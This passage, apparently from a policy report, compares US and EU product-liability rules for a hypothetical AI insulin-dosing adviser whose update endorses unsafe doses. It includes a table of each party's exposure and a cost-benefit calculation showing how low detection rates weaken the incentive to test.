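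Claims that a doctor or hospital used AI carelessly still depend on national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act is enough. Breaches of the AI Act can lead to fines, but the Act does not compensate injured patients.

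### Who would pay for the insulin adviser's update

Suppose the updated adviser endorses a few extra units of insulin, and the patient injects them and suffers a seizure. The table shows the likely position of each party, assuming the adviser has 510(k) clearance in the United States and went on sale in Europe after the new rules took effect.

| Party | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
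| Insulin company | The main defendant, for defective design, failure to warn or negligence; clearance probably does not block the suit | Liable without fault if the adviser is defective, even though the developer made the change |
| Model developer | Liable if a court finds the model itself defective, or if the developer helped to integrate it | Liable for the full amount alongside the insulin company if the model made the adviser defective |
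| Doctor or clinic | Liable only for careless care, such as ignoring alerts | Depends on national law |
| Patient | Arguing for more insulin may reduce the award | A court may reduce the award if the patient was at fault |

In the United States, the threat of liability falls mainly on the insulin company, which is best placed to test the finished product. The developer can more easily find out what the update changed, but it can reasonably doubt that a court would hold it liable. The insulin company may be unable to pay a claim. According to scenarica, American insurers have been able since January 2026 to use standard wording to exclude injuries caused by generative AI from general liability policies. If the company can't pay, a patient with a large claim would have a strong reason to pursue the developer too.

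European law more reliably holds both the model developer and the product maker liable. It also gives the developer a reason to tell the product maker what got worse in an update, since the product maker could then prevent injuries for which both might have to pay. But a developer could pass the cost on to medical customers through higher prices.

In both systems, the threat of liability deters companies only if patients discover what harmed them. American judges sometimes explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 case, under which a company is careless if a precaution would cost less than the probability of harm without it multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that the adviser has 10,000 daily users and makes one unsafe endorsement in 10,000 conversations, as before, and that one such endorsement in 100 causes an injury costing $500,000. The expected loss is about $1.8 million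 a year, so a testing programme that cost $1 million a year and prevented these injuries would be worth the money. But if only one injured patient in five traced the injury to the adviser and won compensation, the company would expect to pay about $365,000 a year and would save money by not testing.
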